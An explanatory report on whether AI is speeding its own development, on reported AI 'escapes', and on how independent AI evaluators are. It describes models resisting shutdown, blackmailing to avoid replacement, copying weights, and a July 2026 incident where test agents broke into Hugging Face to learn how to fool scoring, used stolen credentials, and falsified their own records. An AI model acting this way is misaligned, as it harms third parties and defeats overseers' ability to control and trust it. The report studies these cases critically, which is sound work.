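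### What a self-sustaining loop would look like

If the rate of AI progress doubles and then stays constant, the trend is faster but not explosive. In a self-sustaining loop, the rate would keep rising. Suppose a ten-point gain on an index used to take twelve months and now takes six. In such a loop, the next ten points would take less than six months and the ten after that even less, with staff and computing power growing no faster than before.

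Computing power is the hardest of these to hold constant, because companies keep buying more of it. Kwa estimates that it triples each year. By Greenblatt's formula, that growth multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year even without help from AI, so anyone looking for a feedback loop has to subtract this effect first.

In September, before METR's assessment, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for the process to sustain itself. Naam's reasons are that each advance is harder to find than the last and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace. Naam also admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

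METR's finding that the rate doubled should raise that estimate, since Naam had based it partly on the absence of runaway acceleration, but the finding is not enough to show that the loop has passed 1. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker evidence than seeing progress continue past a point where people had expected a bottleneck.

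A company could get more direct evidence from an experiment than from trend lines. It could randomly assign some research teams its newest model and the others the previous one for a few months, then compare what they discover. Researchers might refuse to take part, as METR's developers did, and ideas would spread between teams. But the comparison would directly measure how much one generation of AI contributes to the next.

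The kind of work AI does also matters. For now, people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training. The investor and writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and forecast that Claude would start leading the company's research in mid-2027. Such a forecast assumes that AI will get better at choosing good questions as quickly as it has got better at answering them. Kinniment and colleagues had models design AI evaluations, and none was clearly useful, which suggests that this hasn't happened so far.

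Evaluators are beginning to test directly whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. Rapid gains on such tasks would be more worrying than another record on a programming benchmark.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will determine how soon the effects arrive. This view is compatible with a doubling of progress on well-specified tasks, but it would be much harder to defend if AI quickly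 got better at choosing research questions.

The next few generations of models should show which of these positions is right. If Anthropic is still progressing at about twice its old rate at the end of 2027, after its researchers have had much better models to work with, the most likely explanation will be that new ideas are getting harder to find as fast as AI speeds up the search.

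## What lies behind reports of AI escaping?

Since late 2024, news sites have repeatedly reported that an AI system "escaped" or tried to. They use the word for three different events. A model can leave its test environment, for instance by reaching the internet from a computer that its developers meant to isolate. It can copy itself by transferring its weights, the numbers from training that it needs to run, to another machine and starting the copy there. It can also block an attempt to shut it down.

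An agent that has reached the internet usually still runs on its developer's chips, so the developer can stop it once somebody notices. A copy on machines the developer doesn't control would be much harder to stop, even if the original had never resisted shutdown.

A report of any of these events means little until we know whether somebody told the model to do it, whether researchers staged the setting, and whether the model affected anything outside the test. A model that breaks out of a practice environment on request has shown that it can escape, but not that it would try to without being asked.

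### Tests in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 news sites reported that OpenAI's o1 had tried to save itself from shutdown. The story came from tests by Apollo Research. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 AISI paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, explains that Apollo gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them that "nothing else matters". The models then found planted information suggesting that their developers wanted something different. In one version of the test, o1 tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5% of runs. In another, it tried to copy what looked like its own weights in about 2%. These were dummy files, so no real weights could have been copied.

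Apollo Research later compared results with and without the forceful wording. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that stronger models schemed more often, though the rates varied a lot between tasks. The released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than an early version, so a model's ability alone does not determine the rate.

Also in December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. It reported that a model from Meta had made running copies of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90%. In a second paper, the group reported the same ability in 11 of 32 systems. The researchers had told the models to replicate and had given them access to their own files, which anyone could already download from the internet. The models had to solve some technical problems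 without help, so the experiments measured a real skill, but no model escaped anyone's control.

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, described the same ability more usefully. It divided self-replication into parts, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights and keeping the copy running, and tested them with 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of solving a typical task within ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. The model struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a copy that would last. AISI concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. The conclusion is too old to show that today's models pose no such threat.

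The blackmail story of May 2025 came from tests at Anthropic, which Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts. Researchers let models read the emails of a fictional user who planned to deactivate the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the user cancelled the plan. Most coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said that if a model emailed the chief executive instead, the team added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane, and kept closing off options this way. Lynch denied that this amounted to telling the model to commit blackmail, because it could always have accepted being replaced.

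That spring Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a shutdown would come partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when they didn't. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that o3 was only trying to finish the problems, as its instructions also required. When they rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, o3 complied every time. Palisade later found that some other models resisted even when the instructions were clearer, so ambiguity explains o3's result better than it explains theirs.

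### The comparison with talking apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they were teaching apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But his recordings of every session showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published these results.

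Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI scheming is repeating the ape researchers' mistakes, such as relying on anecdotes. In one widely told story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

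They also object that many studies have no proper comparison. In one chess study, o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, and they accept that this is hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

They also think researchers haven't settled what would count as scheming. If someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also says another is better, nobody is alarmed when it wavers between the two. But when the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, people treat the same wavering as evidence of a threat to humanity.

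Their last complaint is about words such as "pretending" and "willing", which suggest that a model has stable beliefs and desires. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to shoot anyone after the show. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because most users meet the same character, the helpful assistant. If that character sabotages a shutdown, it hardly matters to the person trying to shut it down whether the model was acting.

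Some replies went well beyond the paper. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, concluded that the methods were "effectively designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better research because they took the risks seriously, and that not every criticism applied to every study. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that his own work was "getting lumped in", although AISI had credited it with a strong control condition. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, replied that Anthropic had always presented it as a stress test and that researchers shouldn't necessarily take the blame for misreadings.

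Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, thought the paper's core recommendations were hard to argue with and suspected that the real disagreement was over how widely its criticisms applied. Whether they apply depends largely on what a study claims. One blackmail message is enough to refute the claim that safety training always prevents blackmail, but we can't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an office from a single contrived scenario, however many messages it produces. The critics were therefore right about the headlines, but had a weaker case against researchers who claimed only that a model was capable of a behavior.

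Researchers had built the situation in each of these tests, and nothing outside the tests was at risk. A sceptic in 2025 could reasonably doubt that models would do such things without being invited to, or that they could do them to a real company.

### An email from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which an early version of the model got out of a secured computer and emailed the researcher running the test. Futurism repeated the detail that the researcher was eating a sandwich in a park at the time.

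A simulated user had asked the model to escape and to send a message, so it was following instructions when it did both. But it also posted details of what it had done on several obscure public websites. This was more worrying, because nobody had asked for the posts and they reached the real internet. Anthropic pointed out that the test computer was separate from the systems holding the model's weights. The model had left its test environment, but it had not copied itself and could not have run without Anthropic.

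### How the account of the July incident changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Hugging Face (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent in its *Security incident disclosure* of July 16, but did not know which model was involved. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible, and added corrections and details a week later. It published a longer technical report on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two METR staff and Greenblatt did that work within limits OpenAI had set on access and publication.

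Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, summarized what outsiders knew on July 29. Four weeks later, several parts of that summary were out of date.

| Question | Account in July | Account on August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What were the agents looking for? | Solutions to the test (OpenAI) | Mainly information about how the test was scored (METR) |
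| How many took part? | "A combination" of models, with no number of agents (OpenAI) | About 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, and about 700 joined the attack (METR) |
| Which models were they? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release" model, later described as a research prototype (OpenAI) | About 95% ran on the prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) |
| Did they recognise that they were exceeding their task? | Perhaps not (Forlini) | Often, according to their written reasoning (METR) |
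| When did OpenAI notice? | Its security team found the activity, on a date it didn't give (OpenAI) | July 19, after several earlier warning signs (OpenAI) |

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a test's scoring system. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but expected the scoring system to fail them for cheating. This motive makes their behaviour look worse than it did in July, when they seemed to have broken in to copy the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

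The new dates were more embarrassing for OpenAI. Its July statement that its own team had discovered the activity was true but easy to misread. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on July 20, a week after it ended.

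OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI disclosed that an alert on June 27 led its staff to a run of the same hacking benchmark, and that the on-call team decided not to stop the run. In early July, agents caused an outage in OpenAI's research systems. The company made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were on the internet again a day later. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

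Late in July the cloud company Modal Labs appeared to be another victim, but Hugging Face then clarified that the agents had used a Modal customer's unsecured service and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. The agents did compromise part of Hugging Face's production systems, download private code, and use accounts at four other services. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

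### What the investigators could not determine

METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises to study more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Many of those records were millions of tokens long, so the team used AI agents for most of the reading. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

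These assistants made mistakes that the team sometimes took a long time to catch. One summarised an action without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the assistants were lying, but could not rule it out and was not confident that it would have noticed.

The records may also be incomplete. METR estimates that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board during the week it studied. The agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained entries they had falsified. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious trials. It found no case of an agent going back to delete evidence, but could not rule it out, particularly after July 13. Its investigation period ended that day, and agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems.

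METR also does not know why so many of the agents stopped early on July 12. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some circumstances, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but METR was not asked to look into that. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it trained the prototype, and Forlini points out that its report leaves out the exact prompt. METR did establish that each agent was instructed to use one specified weakness in a practice target and warned that it would fail if it used any other method.

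The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the anecdotes about the agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes agents that gave up their own chance of success to help the group, including one whose peers asked it to accept "permadeath". METR warns that its AI assistants may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and that its staff could not check every anecdote by hand. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further, describing successive "AI civilisations", a term that VUB, the Free University of Brussels, criticised as anthropomorphic. Agents did divide up work and risk their own scores to help one another, but calling them a civilisation is not further evidence of what they did.

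### "Rogue" agents or careless engineers

The first explanations came out before most of the facts. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) sorts them into three groups. Some people admired the models' ability, others took it as proof of danger, and the rest blamed OpenAI for testing the models' hacking behind a weak barrier with the usual safeguards off. Klonick agrees with the last group and calls OpenAI's first statement criti-hype because it presented a failure of control as evidence of an astonishing product.

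Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", according to The National (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that talk of autonomous models lets the company avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering, according to the AI Now Institute's summary of a programme she spoke to. The August reports support much of this criticism. OpenAI had seen agents misbehave for two months and continued testing.

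The facts don't fit the stronger claim that the whole incident was a publicity stunt. Hugging Face discovered the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI later published a list of warnings it had missed. Gebru and Klonick didn't make this claim, and Klonick explicitly rejects it. But it was common enough on social media that Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* includes a rebuttal.

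Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argued in July that nothing surprising had happened, because breaking into servers is what such systems are built to do in this test. He was right about OpenAI's carelessness, but METR's findings count against the rest of his account. OpenAI had told the agents to attack a practice target in one way and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Instead, hundreds of them worked together against a real company, often after writing that this was outside their task. According to Axios, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

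The hacking test also doesn't seem to explain everything. OpenAI found that in May, agents in ordinary training runs, including one assigned to fill in a spreadsheet, had tried to get around their internet restrictions to obtain missing files.

Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* mostly disliked the word "rogue". Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University said that the system had not gone rogue "in the sci-fi sense" but had found an unexpected route to its goal. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London called it specification gaming, a long-documented problem in which an AI meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose behind it.

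The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts this description of events but doesn't find it reassuring. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world by pursuing that aim. If that AI also "didn't go rogue", the phrase gives us no reason to relax. The two sides disagree less about what the agents did than about whether people should fear a machine with no aims of its own. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the failure was as much one of alignment as of security. A better barrier would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have tried to get through it.

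### Two incidents that were not quite escapes

OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to check their own records. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection on. The models therefore had some reason to think that whatever they reached was part of the exercise, though the three organisations were still affected. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, but they did not need to break out because the connection was already open.

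AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, with no known harm. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The agents overstepped reasonable limits, but they did not leave a closed environment, copy themselves or resist shutdown.

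Anthropic found its incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's rate was about one in 12. This nearly 2,000-fold difference can't be attributed to the agents' behavior alone, because every agent in AISI's test could reach the internet, while Anthropic's total includes every run it reviewed, even any that offered no chance to do damage.

### Which doubts remain

The July incident showed that such behaviour also occurs outside the stories that researchers write for models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or invented a villain for them to blackmail, and the victim was a real company with its own security team. The incident also showed that agents can carry out a long attack, which a test with dummy files cannot show.

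The events did not show models copying themselves or resisting shutdown, so they do not support the fears raised by the Fudan papers and the shutdown tests. Neither behavior appears among METR's main findings or in OpenAI's summary, and several agents ended their own runs early to help the others.

The incident also doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. About 700 (58%) of the 1,200 agents in contact with one another joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Those 1,200 were unusual because many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that the hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents also ran on an unusually persistent prototype, without the safeguards that customers' models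 have. OpenAI says those safeguards would have detected the behaviour. METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions, but didn't test this.

Summerfield and colleagues' 2025 demand for proper comparisons is therefore still reasonable. In an environment that is really closed, researchers could give the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks, with and without its normal safeguards, and with and without a plain statement of what is off limits. The results would show how much each condition contributed, which nobody can work out from a single incident where they all occurred together.

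## How independent are the evaluators?

Running that comparison on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would require OpenAI's permission. The company has deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and told METR that even OpenAI's researchers can't use it. Evaluators often face milder versions of this obstacle because the companies they assess control most of what they need.

### What evaluators need from companies

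Evaluators' independence depends most on access. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models since 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can test a released American model as an ordinary customer, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or the records of how it behaved in training. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the recent acceleration appears only if you count the companies' unreleased models.

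Evaluators may also need permission to publish. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval to publish the review. Anthropic could redact any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or veto it altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But outsiders would not see a vetoed review, so this case doesn't show that vetoes are harmless.

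METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access and computing. METR used about $400,000 of credits in six days at OpenAI, so an evaluator that refused all such help would have needed a large budget to do the same analysis.

People also move between AI companies and the groups that evaluate them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the review of Anthropic's report, used to work at OpenAI. This experience is useful because few people outside the companies know how they train their best models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A ban on shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest for an evaluator who hopes to work at the company later.

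Companies have a legitimate reason to limit what outsiders see, because training secrets shared with an evaluator could be stolen from the evaluator as well as from the company. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and tried in May to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. The May attempt failed, and METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but it calls both incidents near-misses.

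### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's two large inquiries of 2026 had very different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI is speeding up the company's research | Seven agreed questions about the Hugging Face attack |
| Time | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff | Six days on site, with three investigators |
| Evidence | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Agents' messages, about 1,300 records of their work, and talks with nine researchers |
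| Use of the key models | METR did not ask for it or get it | METR could not run the prototype |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |
| What METR could reveal about redactions | That they had happened, and whether findings depended on them | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention |
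| Payment | None, but free tokens | None, but about $400,000 of free credits |

METR had about 140 working days at Anthropic and at most 18 on site at OpenAI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected and had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

Readers of the Anthropic assessment got much less. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's claim that nothing obvious would stop research from speeding up further. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

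Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and anyone worried about the speed of AI progress should want such information kept secret. But a reader can't tell whether a missing passage contained a research method or something embarrassing. METR's right to say where redactions mattered helps, because it at least prevents a company from passing off a censored report as complete.

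OpenAI let METR publish far more detail about a much narrower subject. The seven questions covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI added the last of these. The agreement left out the questions most likely to embarrass the company: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and fixes worked.

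Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as July 7 to 13. The official period began on June 26, but nearly all the records METR read were from July 7 or later. Neither period included the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited METR's team back twice after the team raised questions about the data. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it received 1,196 records from a broader search. METR says the extra visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. For instance, the team had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on the third visit that the word usually meant one agent, the main organiser, which had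 assigned work to many of the others.

OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

The clearest evidence of dependence is in a footnote to METR's report. The investigators write that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their claims, but the prospect of losing access influenced the report without anyone at OpenAI having to threaten to withdraw it.

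### Is limited access better than none?

One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could withhold credits and access next time. The commenter praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on those terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, has by law. Another commenter thought the team was far too small.

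Others accepted the terms as a condition of learning anything. A LessWrong moderator called the report limited but "much better than just having a first party report". Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to redact less, but preferred a censored report to none.

The record favours publishing under such terms. Without METR, the public would probably still believe that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to get the answers to a test, and that Anthropic was well short of doubling its pace. But a company shouldn't get credit for independent scrutiny of questions it kept out of scope. OpenAI can cite METR's inquiry on what its agents did in the second week of July, but not on whether it has fixed the problem.

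### One model reading another's records

METR also depended on OpenAI for the AI assistants that read the evidence. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an assistant glossed over an agent's use of stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent description. METR had a second assistant review the case, and that assistant suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

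Many of the errors were more ordinary. One assistant left a lot of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A search for falsified records found 96 but missed several, including some by the agent that had started the main message board, so METR's figure of about 7% is probably too low.

Commenters on LessWrong asked whether METR could have used Anthropic's Claude or a model with downloadable weights instead. If Sol was lenient because it resembled the agents, a model from another company might be less lenient, but it could still make the same careless mistakes. Investigators could measure how often that happens by planting records of known misconduct among the real ones. If they planted 50 cases and the assistants caught them all, the chance of missing a similar case would be below about 6%, at 95% confidence. This test would not work on an assistant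 that recognised the planted cases and behaved well only on them.

METR says that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. With more time, people could check more of the AI assistants' work, which would reduce this dependence on AI too.

### Do evaluators think like the companies?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes METR as having "close ties to the industry it monitors" and calls the Anthropic assessment "commissioned". That word suggests a paying client, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment. Salvaggio's stronger objection is to the method, because the assessment relied heavily on benchmarks with machine-checkable answers, which companies also use to train their models. If evaluators and companies measure progress the same way, they can make the same mistakes without anyone being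 dishonest.

METR has contradicted companies often enough to show that it doesn't simply repeat what they say. In a 2025 trial, it found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, an unfavorable result for companies selling coding tools. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold that the company said it had not reached.

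The November disagreement is a weaker test of independence than it seems, because it is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is progressing twice as fast as before. But crossing a safety threshold is awkward for a company that promises caution.

The 2025 trial is better evidence, because its result was plainly unwelcome and METR didn't need any company's secrets to get it, since the developers used products that anyone could buy. METR later undercut its own finding by warning that its follow-up trial probably underestimated how much AI helped. An organisation committed to either hype or scepticism would have been unlikely to publish both the original result and the warning.

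However, these examples all come from published work, so they can't show which criticisms evaluators toned down or which inquiries companies refused. METR's footnote suggests that some toning down happens. Shared assumptions also affect which subjects evaluators choose. METR concentrates on catastrophic risks and loss of control, so someone who thinks AI's main harms lie elsewhere will find little of its work relevant, however honest it is.

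### Proposals for stronger scrutiny

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members have company hardware and desks, can use nearly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and can publish their risk analysis without a veto. They therefore don't need the approval that Jurkovic and colleagues needed. Anthropic can still redact, and did so heavily three weeks later. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so METR's judgement need not be the only one.

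METR wants developers to help it answer a fixed set of questions about the risk of losing control of AI. They cover whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment than a company's known incidents suggest, whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. If companies agreed to the questions in advance, they would find it harder to leave out awkward ones after an incident.

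The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for investigating serious incidents. Independent investigators would run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This could take weeks or months, but investigators would no longer have to rely on records the company had selected. However, METR published the plan just before it agreed to OpenAI's much narrower terms, and it has no power to require better ones.

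Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors, and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives December 31, 2026 as the deadline. Anthropic made this pledge by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Companies would then no longer decide each time whether to invite outside scrutiny. But a company that hires an auditor can replace it, which could create the financial dependence that METR avoids by refusing payment.

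The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due. Cotra (2026) warns against this order in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to check it, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish evidence first, so that researchers can debate what a good standard would be. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic so lawmakers could see what the company removed from METR's report, even if the public couldn't.

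The European Commission can already act without a company's consent. Since August 2, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Evaluators would then no longer depend on companies' goodwill for access, provided the law covers the model. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption protects tests like the ones that went wrong in July. The Commission also needs people who can examine such models, and METR already gives its AI Office technical assistance.

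## Have warnings about self-improvement and escape cost the field credibility?

Better access would let evaluators give better-founded warnings, but these will only matter if people believe them. One view is that AI companies and researchers have raised so many false alarms that people now discount whatever they say. The opposing view is that more people now believe warnings that sounded like science fiction a few years ago, because events have begun to match them.

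Jones (2026) complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that the industry has spent years announcing imminent dangers, from mass unemployment to loss of control, and that "none of that has come to pass". This claim is too strong, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months before the essay appeared. But Jones also believes that AI poses serious risks, for instance to critical infrastructure, and worries that constant exaggeration makes people take those risks less seriously.

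*Preference Cascade*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the second. It describes people "finally" admitting that they thought AI might kill everyone, first a few, then a great many. In a preference cascade, people who privately hold a belief keep quiet until enough others voice it, and speak up together. So a rush of new statements can happen without many people changing their minds.

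### Why it matters who raises the alarm

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a danger once somebody has warned of it:

P(danger | alarm) = P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) / P(alarm)

Suppose you think a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A company would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real, and 60% of the time if it were not. The chance that the danger is real and the company warns of it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of a false warning is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. After a warning, the probability that the danger is real is 0.09/0.63, or about 14%. If the warning comes from someone who would give it only 10% of the time when the danger was not real, the 0.54 becomes 0.09 and the probability rises to 50%.

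| How often the source warns when there is no danger | Belief after an alarm | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

A source in the last row warns just as often when there is nothing to fear, so you learn nothing from it either way.

More warnings add evidence only if they are independent. Four independent warnings from people who each have a 60% false-alarm rate should raise your belief from 10% to 36%. If three of the four people are repeating the first, your belief should stay at 14%, where one warning would put it. Warnings from colleagues at one AI company should put it somewhere in between, since colleagues have seen much of the same evidence and talk to one another.

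We can also calculate how much a false alarm reduces a source's credibility. Suppose you think a source is equally likely to be careful, with a 10% false-alarm rate, or careless, with a 60% rate. If it warns of something that turns out to be harmless, you should be 86% sure that it is careless. Its next warning should raise your belief that the danger is real to 16%, instead of the 22% it would have reached without the false alarm.

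This calculation requires a false alarm, and few warnings of AI catastrophe have been proved false so far. If the risk of extinction is 10% over ten years, spread evenly, the chance of surviving the first three years is about 97%. Three uneventful years are therefore almost no evidence against such a forecast, though they don't support it either.

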